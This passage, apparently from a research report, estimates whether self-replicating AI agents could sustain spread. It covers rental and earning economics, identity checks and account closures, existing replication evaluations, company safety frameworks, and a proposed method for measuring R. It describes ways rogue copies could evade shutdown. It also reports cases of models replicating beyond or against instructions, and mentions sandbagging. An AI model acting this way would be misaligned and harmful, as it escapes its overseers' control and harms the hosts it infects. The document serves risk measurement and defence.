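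In this example, a 10% fall in earnings halves R. For an agent that breaks into computers, a 10% fall in any of the four factors lowers R by only 10%. Because profit is the difference between two larger numbers, earnings and costs, a small error in estimating either can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether an agent's R is above the threshold.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for an agent to survive without human support. Its expected revenue must cover its operating costs, and new copies must start faster than existing ones are taken down. The second condition is the same as R > 1. In the example, each copy launches 0.1 others a day and has a one-in-20 daily chance of being shut down, so R is 2.0. Covering costs is much easier than keeping R above 1. A copy that earns $25 a day covers its costs, but its R is 0.33, so its lineage dies out.

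The formula also assumes that a copy keeps its savings when its account closes. With a profit of $6 a day, a copy needs ten days to save enough to launch another, and many copies won't last that long. If copies instead lose their savings, and closure is equally likely at every moment, R falls from 2.0 to 1.5. For a copy that earns $27 a day, R falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

Copies could avoid this loss by sharing a wallet, but Qu and colleagues point out that the developer could then stop them from reproducing by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues also expect early versions to pay their developers in some way. A developer who took half the profit would halve R.

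### The cost of running a copy

Running costs of $24 a day are close to the current price of renting a modest GPU. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives a price of $0.97 an hour for an L40S in October 2026, or about $23 a day, which leaves 72 cents a day for other costs. An L40S has 48 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four machines in the Palisade experiments.

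The table shows what a copy would have to earn on different hardware, which is the rent plus the same 72 cents and $3 a day to pay for a successor ($60 over 20 days). The B200 price is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the other prices are from Mills.

| Hardware | Price per hour | Rent per day | Daily earnings for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
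| L40S | $0.97 | $23 | $27 |
| A100 | $1.35 | $32 | $36 |
| Two A100s | $2.70 | $65 | $69 |
| H100 | $2.73 | $66 | $69 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $228 | $232 |

Rents vary by far more than the copy's profit margin. In mid-October, customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The difference is $19 a day. The L40S cost $0.88 an hour until September, and at that price the example's R would have been 2.7.

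An agent that finds a bargain would have a much higher R. On 3 December, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live* index listed a GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory, enough for Qwen3.5-122B, for $0.50 an hour, or $12 a day. At that rent, a copy that earned $30 a day would have an R of nearly 6, but only as long as it could find more machines at the same price.

*Personality self-replicators* points out that agents that copy only their text files can run on a cheap or even free server. They have to pay an AI company for the model instead. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's figure of about $1 an hour for running MiniMax M2.5, which again comes to about $24 a day.

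### What agents earn

Evidence on earnings is much weaker than evidence on rents. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a post on the blog of an AI agent called samiopenlife, reports costs of $30 a day and earnings of 63 cents a day. Qu and colleagues cite a more successful agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is almost $29 a day, which would give an R of 1.5 in the worked example. But the $200 figure comes from a post by the agent's builder, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

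Trading looks less promising. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed over 1,900 AI-related cryptocurrency projects and examined ten that claimed to invest. Most of the agents did not trade on their own, and the median investor lost money on every platform. The agents' treasuries still held over $30 million in paper gains, while people who bought the agents' tokens lost $191.7 million overall. An agent may therefore be able to raise money from token buyers even if it invests badly.

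Agents' ability to do freelance work has changed the most. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited agents' poor results on the Remote Labor Index as a reason to doubt that agents could support themselves. The index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional, and the best agent they cited did so 2.5% of the time. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Work quality is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was. An agent would still have to find clients and get paid, and one that relied on Claude would need an account with Anthropic.

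Income from crime is very uneven. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced about $28 million in payments to the ransomware Netwalker but only about $14,000 to NotPetya, which did far more damage than most malware. If copies of an AI earn money this unevenly, they will also spread unevenly, which makes early extinction more likely.

### A simulated fleet that rents its own servers

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes programs that rent servers, share videos and pay for their own copies in bitcoin. The programs contain no AI and follow fixed rules. The researchers ran the real code against a simulated server marketplace and a private bitcoin network. A server cost €98 for 30 days. Every 12 hours, each program checked whether it could afford a copy and still have about 90 days of rent left. If so, it paid for the copy's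 first 30 days and gave the copy 40% of its own remaining bitcoin.

In one run, the first program received €10,000, and neither it nor its copies earned anything. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. An observer who watched only the first month would have seen rapid growth, although every copy was losing money. An agent that stole a large sum once could spread in the same way and then disappear, so a test of self-sustaining spread has to continue after the starting money runs out.

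In the other run, the researchers paid each program up to ten times its rent. About half of the payments failed, but the rest still came to several times what a program needed. Over 510 days the fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths. Its size stayed mostly between 40 and 80 because the researchers suspended the income whenever the fleet reached 60 programs and resumed it when the fleet fell to 40. The run shows that the copying works when money is plentiful. It did not test whether real customers would pay, and neither run included account closures.

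Copies also inherited slightly different levels of caution about spending. The less cautious programs reproduced about 50% faster while they had income, and they died no faster when it stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the pauses in income were too short to put them at a disadvantage. In a market with steady income, selection could therefore favour copies that spend money on reproduction sooner.

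### Competition for income

Copies that sell the same service compete for the same customers. Suppose each additional copy lowers every copy's daily earnings by one cent. The first few copies earn about $30 a day and have an R of about 2.0. When there are 300 copies, each earns $27 a day, R is 1.0 and growth stops. If the number rises above 300, closures outnumber launches until it falls back. A worm eventually runs out of vulnerable hosts, but customers can pay again every day, so the number of copies could stay near 300 for as long as the market lasts.

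The size of the market determines how many copies it can sustain. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts 2023 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate someone the victim does business with, at $2.9 billion. If copies took 1% of that, they would earn about $79,000 a day, enough to sustain 2,900 copies at $27 a day each. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field. This makes an R above 1 easier to achieve, but a narrow field also supports fewer copies.

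Legitimate companies can run the same open-weight models on the same GPUs as rogue copies. They don't have to replace a closed account every 20 days, so in the example they break even at $24 a day, while rogue copies need $27 to sustain their numbers. If competition pushes earnings down to $25 a day, a company can stay in business, but the rogue copies die out. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that agents will do well because they can work for much less than a human, but this gives them no advantage over a company that also uses agents.

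Rogue copies are more likely to find lasting income in markets where legitimate companies won't compete. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that their fleet's storage costs about ten times as much as ordinary commercial storage, so they would sell it to people whose files other services might remove. Fraud is another such market, but it gives providers and the police a reason to intervene.

### Identity checks and account closures

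A cloud company can raise the launch cost by making accounts harder to open, or reduce D by closing them sooner. In the worked example, either doubling the launch cost to $120 or halving D to ten days lowers R from 2.0 to 1.0, and doing both lowers it to 0.5.

Cryptocurrency helps an agent avoid a bank's identity checks, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that administrators can still shut down the server it runs on. *Personality self-replicators* proposes that hosting companies look for servers that frequently call AI models, and that payment companies apply stricter identity checks to suspected agents. A copy that runs its own weights makes no such calls, and its heavy GPU use looks much like any other customer's. Hosting companies would have to recognise it by its payments, its network traffic or complaints from its victims.

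Qu and colleagues reply that agents can spread across many providers and countries, so central control affects their "prevalence, not existence". This is a reasonable claim about whether a few agents could survive somewhere, but providers can stop sustained spread without catching every copy. They only have to keep R below 1, and agents limited to the least careful providers have fewer machines to rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse designed their fleet for a single marketplace, SporeStack, which sells servers for bitcoin and requires no email address. They acknowledge that a price rise or an outage there would delay launches across the fleet.

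Larger populations also attract more attention. Suppose that once 100 copies are committing fraud, an investigation cuts D from 20 days to 10. Each copy then earns $29 a day and R is 0.83, so the population shrinks instead of growing to 300.

However, enforcement may not have a lasting effect. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malware. In 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. Qu and colleagues add that legal penalties may not deter people who release an agent anonymously or for ideological reasons.

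### Measuring the factors

Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend. A supervised trial could give agents real accounts and a fixed budget, then track their profit past the point where the budget would run out without income. Repeating the trial with ten agents and then a hundred in the same market would show how quickly competition lowers earnings.

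Such a trial would not give a realistic D, because either the providers would know about it or the researchers would be deceiving them. RepliBench, a set of tests from the AI Security Institute, includes tasks on obtaining computing power, but success on them doesn't show how long a real account would stay open either. Cloud and payment companies have the best evidence, since their records could show how many fraudulent applications they reject, how long the accounts they approve stay open, and how often closing one account leads them to related ones.

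The effect of enforcement is the hardest to measure in advance because it may appear only when a population is large. The closest substitute would be to compare how long small and large criminal groups have kept their rented servers.

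## What replication evaluations measure and what they should measure

The best-known replication evaluations test whether an agent can copy itself. They therefore measure parts of q, the chance that an attempt yields a fertile replica, but provide very little information about the other three factors of R.

### What existing evaluations measure

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the real world. One was to set up an open model on a rented server, and another was to write a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. The researchers supplied account details for most tasks and overrode refusals to test ability rather than willingness. The agents solved only the easiest tasks. Each agent tried each task once, so there are no success rates to put into a formula. Tests like these can show that an agent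 is too weak to replicate, but they give little information about one that passes.

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the weights out of storage, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The five models tested could rent cloud servers and write self-propagating programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families, and on nine when only the hardest variants counted.

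Those scores are for "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a score of 50% requires a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. That standard is reasonable for installing software, where failures do little harm, but too generous for an identity check, where a few failures may get the applicant blocked.

Scores on separate steps also don't show how often an agent would complete the whole process. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of four necessary steps completes all four about 6% of the time if the steps are independent. The AI Security Institute's later figure of 60% for 2025 likewise measures success on tests of this kind, not how fast an agent would spread.

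Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole copying process. They told 32 AI systems to copy themselves to a device the systems could already access, and ran ten trials with each. Eleven systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Copying also succeeded on some targets with problems such as missing software or too little disk space, so counting only well-equipped machines may understate how many hosts could run a copy.

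A trial succeeded if the copied model and its harness were running and answered requests. Pan and colleagues argue that such a copy could replicate in turn, but the trials did not require it to. Ten trials are too few to show that a system can't replicate, because a system that fails all ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. At that rate, a replica would need only four susceptible targets to replace itself.

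*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when nobody tells them to replicate. The researchers put 21 models in charge of services on a computing cluster. In one scenario, demand rose until the service became too slow, and the agent could add copies of itself with a single command. Making some copies was the right response, so the researchers counted how often an agent made more than the task needed. More than half of the models had a pronounced tendency to do this. Qwen2.5-72B made 66 copies over ten trials in which 20 would have been enough, while Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly 20.

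The overuse rate can miss disobedience. In a variant of the test where the instructions forbade the agent to consume cluster resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in 20% of trials, down from 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made them in every trial. Claude's overuse rate stayed at zero because it never made more copies than the task needed.

The effect of willingness on R depends on what copies inherit. Suppose an agent that always tries to replicate would have an R of 2. If each copy decides afresh and only 20% of them try, R is 0.4. If copies inherit the decision along with the agent's memory, R is still 2 once the first agent has decided to try. Zhang and colleagues did not follow the copies to see which happens. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has since added a scenario in which agents face repeated threats of termination.

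The table compares the four evaluations with the factors of R.

| Evaluation | Attempts per day (c) | Susceptible share of targets (s) | Chance of a fertile copy (q) | Days active (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Some steps, one try each | One task, on restarting |
| Black and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Steps scored separately, best of ten tries | Whether agents can set up lasting copies |
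| Pan and colleagues | Not measured | Set to 1, since access was granted | Running copies, fertile or not | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured | Set to 1, since the cluster supplied machines | Running copies, and willingness to make them | Not measured |

The D column is the weakest because an agent's lifetime depends partly on how soon somebody notices it, and none of these tests measured that. They did test whether an agent can restart itself after a reboot, which probably helps it last longer. The Palisade and Toronto experiments of 2026 added break-ins and later generations of replicas, but the researchers still chose the targets, and no defenders removed replicas during the main runs.

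### Replication in company safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up its earlier Model Autonomy category and moved replication to a less demanding one. Of that category's parts, only AI self-improvement stayed among the "Tracked Categories", for which OpenAI tests models before deployment and prepares safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI explained that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough.

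Two of the five criteria that a Tracked Category must meet are that tests can closely track the potential for harm, and that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Whether an outbreak could be remedied depends largely on R and D. An outbreak with an R of 0.5 ends by itself, while one with an R of 5 on devices that nobody maintains might be nearly impossible to remedy. A test of whether an agent can copy itself doesn't distinguish between these outbreaks, so OpenAI had some reason to consider replication hard to track, but better measurements would remove that reason.

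The category's definition also leaves out much of what earlier sections described. It covers agents that survive, replicate and cause severe harm without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, so an agent that spread by advanced hacking would fall under Cybersecurity instead. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds concern finding flaws and attacking well-defended systems, abilities that affect s and the break-in part of q. They do not cover how reliably a copy works afterwards or how long it lasts.

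Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) mentioned autonomous replication, but its tests looked for the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered this ability an important checkpoint on the way to automated AI research and possibly to replication. In METR's tests in November 2025, an OpenAI model reached the lower end of that range, but METR still considered even the ability to do 20-hour tasks insufficient for rogue replication. The checkpoint was therefore an early warning rather than a measure of replication itself.

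Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and none is defined by replication. However, the policy now requires Risk Reports, which must explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm, and the safeguards fit together. An estimate of R would suit such a report well because it combines the same kinds of information.

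OpenAI is revising its framework too. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised revisions to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers loss of control, including cases where people cannot reliably shut a model down. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. So there is an opportunity to add environmental measurements, although neither company has committed to estimating R.

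### A design for measuring R

An evaluation of spread should record how many fertile offspring each replica produces, including the replicas that produce none. In the simulation of AI assistants described earlier, 53% of infected assistants infected no others. Leaving those assistants out would roughly double the estimate of R. The counts also show how unevenly the agent spreads, which affects how likely an outbreak is to die out early.

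A copy that made no further copies during the test may be sterile, or it may have been unlucky or short of targets. To count fertile offspring, evaluators can give each copy ten attempts at a standard, easy target at the end of the test. This would identify most fertile copies, but one with a 20% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, so the count needs a small upward correction.

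The test should run for several generations, each with many different parents and the same mix of targets. Evaluators could then tell whether copies deteriorate, which Palisade's rounds left unclear.

Targets should come from measured populations of hosts. Internet measurement groups could divide the machines they observe into types, according to hardware and likely weaknesses, and estimate how common each type is. A laboratory could then build examples of each type and test the agent against them. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type among an agent's targets, and q₁, q₂ and so on are its success rates against them, the product of s and q is

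s × q = p₁ × q₁ + p₂ × q₂ + …

Suppose that 1% of targets are neglected servers and 4% are better-kept servers. The rest are not susceptible. The agent infects the neglected servers in 60% of attempts and the better-kept ones in 5%. Then s × q is 0.6% + 0.2%, or 0.8%. If the agent makes five attempts a day for 30 days, R is 150 × 0.8%, or 1.2.

Working by type avoids applying one average success rate to very different machines. It also makes updates easier, because either the server counts or the agent's success rates can be updated without measuring the other again. If owners patch half of the neglected servers, s × q falls to 0.5% and R to 0.75. If a new model succeeds against the better-kept servers half the time, s × q rises to 2.6% and R to 3.9.

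Some tests should include defenders who have the tools and working hours of an ordinary company. Evaluators would record when the defenders first notice a replica, when they recognise that it is spreading, and when they remove each copy. Those times can differ greatly, and a fast alarm has little effect on D if nobody acts on it.

OpenAI has published targets of this kind for its own research systems. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A replication in Palisade's four-machine chain took 54 minutes on average, so a response that met both targets would leave an agent time for about one more copy. But the targets don't show how fast OpenAI actually responds, and the first 30 minutes begin only once its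 monitoring has detected something. The targets also apply to one of the most closely watched computing environments in the world, so they don't indicate how long a replica would last on someone's television box.

No single organisation has all the data. AI laboratories and evaluation institutes can measure c and q, because they have the agents and realistic tools to give them. Measurement groups can estimate s, provided they and the laboratories agree on what counts as a target.

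Incident responders and cloud companies have the best evidence on D. Responders know how long intruders stayed in a network before someone found them, but they miss the intrusions nobody found, so their average is probably too short. Cloud companies know when every account opened and closed. They can also miss an agent that looks like an ordinary customer, but they could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of unreported accounts.

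### Why the average over a whole outbreak is misleading

Estimating R by dividing the number of offspring in a test by the number of replicas gives almost the same answer for every outbreak. If an outbreak starts with one agent and reaches N replicas, including the original, N − 1 of them are offspring, so the average is always (N − 1)/N.

In the Toronto experiments, an average run produced 20.4 replicas from one original agent, so the average number of offspring per agent was 20.4/21.4, or 0.95. This does not show that the worm was just below the threshold of 1, because a worm that took over all 33 hosts would have scored about 0.97 whether it needed an hour or a year.

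The same thing happens in an outbreak that is still growing. Suppose each replica makes three others, and evaluators stop the test after the third generation. There are then 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 replicas with 39 offspring, an average of 0.975 each. The first 13 replicas made three each, and the last 27 made none because the test ended before they could.

An estimate of R should therefore come from early in an outbreak, when most susceptible hosts are still uninfected, and should account for replicas that are still active when observation ends. Evaluators can do this by counting births (new replicas that can themselves replicate), removals, and replica-days (one replica active for one day). Suppose they launch 10 agents on a large test network with defenders and, over a week, record 12 births, 5 removals and 100 replica-days.

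The birth rate is 12/100, or 0.12 per replica per day. The removal rate is 5/100 per day, so D is 20 days, and

R = 0.12 × 20 = 2.4

This is the number of births divided by the number of removals. The naive average would have been 12 offspring among 22 replicas, or 0.55. The naive estimate of D would also have been much too low, because the five replicas that defenders removed lasted at most a week each, and the other 17 were still running.

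The method assumes that births and removals happen at constant rates. If defenders get better at recognising the agent after the first few removals, D will fall and the estimate will be too high. If new replicas spend a day setting up before they attack anything, the birth rate measured early in the test will be too low. Longer tests can reveal both problems.

Small counts also make R hard to estimate. With 12 births and five removals, the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 0.8 to 9, so even this apparently clear result is compatible with an R below 1. If the true R is 2, evaluators need about 35 births and removals in total for an even chance of showing that it is above 1. If the true R is 1.2, they need about 460. A network of 33 hosts can't produce 460 without reinfections, and R falls as uninfected hosts run out. Evaluators would have to correct for this decline or combine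 the early stages of many separate runs.

If nobody removes replicas, as in the main Toronto runs, the method cannot estimate R. The runs still give a birth rate, but D has to come from another source.

### A full estimate

Until such tests exist, the available figures allow a rough estimate of R and its uncertainty. For an agent that carries its own open-weight model and attacks the exposed model servers counted earlier, the table gives a low, middle and high value for each factor. The last column gives the value at which R would equal 1 if the other three factors had their middle values.

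| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per day (c) | 1 | 5 | 25 | 71 |
| Susceptible share of targets (s) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 14 |
| Chance of a fertile replica (q) | 5% | 20% | 80% | None (over 100%) |
| Days active (D) | 2 | 14 | 98 | 200 |

The low value of c is close to the rate in the Toronto experiments, where the replicas in a week-long run together made about 66 attempts, or roughly one per replica per day if their number grew steadily. The high value is about one attempt an hour, as in the Palisade trials. The middle value of s is the earlier guess for exposed servers. The low and high values are ten times smaller and ten times larger, because that guess was based on two assumed shares.

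For q, the low value is slightly below the 6% that Palisade measured when each parent also had to launch its copy against the next target. The high value is about the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 installed running copies, which open-weight models may reach in time. For D, the low value is the average length of a Mozi infection in 2025. The middle value assumes that companies remove an agent as soon as they detect it. They take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, which corresponds to an average of about 14 days (10/0.69) if an agent has the same chance of being noticed every day. The high value is somewhat longer than the 11-week estimate for Conficker, which assumes that the worm was still spreading.

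With all four middle values, R is 5 × 0.005 × 0.2 × 14, or 0.07. With all four low values it is 0.00005, and with all four high values it is 98. These extremes differ by a factor of about two million, but it is very unlikely that every factor is at the same end of its range.

For a more realistic range, suppose that each true value has a 90% chance of lying between the low and high values, that it is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor, and that the four errors are independent. The high values exceed the middle ones by factors of 5, 10, 4 and 7. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, so the combined factor F satisfies

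(log F)² = (log 5)² + (log 10)² + (log 4)² + (log 7)²

This gives an F of about 40. Dividing and multiplying 0.07 by 40 gives a 90% range for R of 0.002 to 2.8. The chance that R is above 1 is about 12%.

The susceptible share, s, accounts for 39% of the total uncertainty (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale), compared with 28% for D, 19% for c and 14% for q. Most replication research so far has gone into q, but measuring q perfectly would reduce the factor of 40 only to about 30. Measuring s perfectly would reduce it to 18, and measuring both s and D perfectly would reduce it to about 8.

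This ranking depends on the ranges, and the range for s is wide because nobody has measured s. But the result does not depend heavily on the factor of ten. If the range for s were as narrow as the range for D, s and D together would still cause 63% of the uncertainty.

In the middle case, no single factor reaches its break-even value within its range. Even an agent that never failed against a susceptible host would have an R of only 0.35, so improving q alone would not be enough. But any two factors at their high values bring R above 1, even c and q, which together give 1.4.

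That is a reason to doubt that the errors are independent. A more skilful model would probably work faster, break into more kinds of machine and make working copies more often, so c, s and q would rise together. If the errors in these three factors were perfectly correlated, the chance of an R above 1 would be about 22% instead of 12%. The factors s and D could also rise together, since owners who leave a server open may be slow to notice an intruder.

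An evaluation report could present all this in a few lines: a middle estimate of 0.07 for R, a 90% range of 0.002 to 2.8, and a 12% to 22% chance that the agent is above the threshold. A capability evaluation would report that the same agent copies itself in 20% of attempts. Readers of that figure might think the danger much greater or much smaller than the estimate of R suggests.

### Objections

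An intelligent agent could change the factors that determine R by changing its strategy. It might look for neglected servers, attack only at night or stop for a month after nearly being caught. R can still describe such an agent, because R is the average number of offspring under whatever strategy the agent uses, but this is a reason not to estimate R by multiplying four numbers from separate tests. Evaluators can partly address this problem by letting the agent choose its targets and timing in a mixed test network with defenders, and by telling it to spread as widely as possible. They should then report R for the best strategy it finds.

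An agent could also hide its ability during the test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and recommends either finding a way to overcome it or assuming a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. The upper limit is easy to set for q, which can't exceed 100%, but it is less useful for s. If every server were susceptible and the other factors had their middle values, R would be 14, so the conservative assumption would put almost any agent above the threshold. Evaluators would need independent evidence about how many servers even the best human hackers can't break into.

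A test can show that an agent has a high R, but a low result shows only that the agent did not spread well with the strategies it tried. It might spread better with a strategy that nobody has thought of, so any measured R is closer to a lower limit on the worst case than to an upper one.

A second objection, that spread below the threshold can still do harm, is correct, so evaluations should report more than R. They can also report the expected number of infections per launch, which is 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. At an R of 0.07, a thousand launches would infect about 1,075 hosts. Nearly all the harm would come from the launches themselves, so stopping the people responsible would prevent most of it. At an R of 0.9, the same number of launches would infect about 10,000 hosts. To estimate harm, evaluators also need the damage per host. GovAI's survey on AI-assisted worms gives one example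 of converting a capability into expected damage.

R = 1 is also a poor safety limit, because an agent measured at 0.9 might exceed it after a small improvement or in a slightly different environment. A company could set its trigger for extra safeguards much lower, for example at the point where the upper end of the range for R reaches 1, which the agent in the worked estimate would already have passed.

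Critics could also say that data on the environment will be out of date before anyone uses them. After the OpenSSL flaw of 2002, the share of vulnerable servers changed substantially in the first two weeks, then hardly at all until a worm appeared. New flaws can suddenly increase the number of susceptible hosts. A company that evaluates a model once before release would therefore rely on figures that may soon be wrong.

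Host numbers change, which is a reason to count them regularly rather than leave them out. Capability tests also depend on an environment, but researchers invented it, and how much it differs from the real one is unknown from the start. If laboratories record success rates for each type of host, they can recalculate R whenever new counts arrive. They can also work out in advance how many machines of a given type an agent would need to break even, and ask measurement groups to watch for that number. D probably changes more slowly because it depends on habits and staffing, though better automated detection could shorten it.

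The objection about safety is the hardest to answer. A fully realistic test would let a capable agent spread freely among real targets, which is what the test is meant to help prevent. Even closed tests can go wrong. The Toronto researchers missed one agent when they tried to shut down an early run, and it spread across their test network again. After a security incident in 2026 involving its own models, OpenAI suspended research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and resumed them only under stricter isolation.

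Measuring the factors separately avoids much of this risk, because no single test then has to include everything an outbreak would need. Laboratories can measure q on isolated machines. Measurement groups can estimate s by counting hosts without breaking into any. To measure D, volunteer companies could run a harmless program that fills memory and uses a GPU as a replica would, but contains no model and cannot copy itself. They would record how long their staff take to find it. Only the tests with defenders need working replicators, and those tests can use weaker agents on networks with no outside connection.

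However, separate tests miss the links between factors. For example, neglected machines tend to be both easy to enter and slow to recover. A few combined tests in closed networks would show how large the resulting error is. Publishing the results is also risky because a detailed list of which types of host an agent can infect, and how many exist, would help an attacker choose targets. Evaluators could publish R with its range and the combined value of s, and give the breakdown by host type only to the people who can patch the machines.
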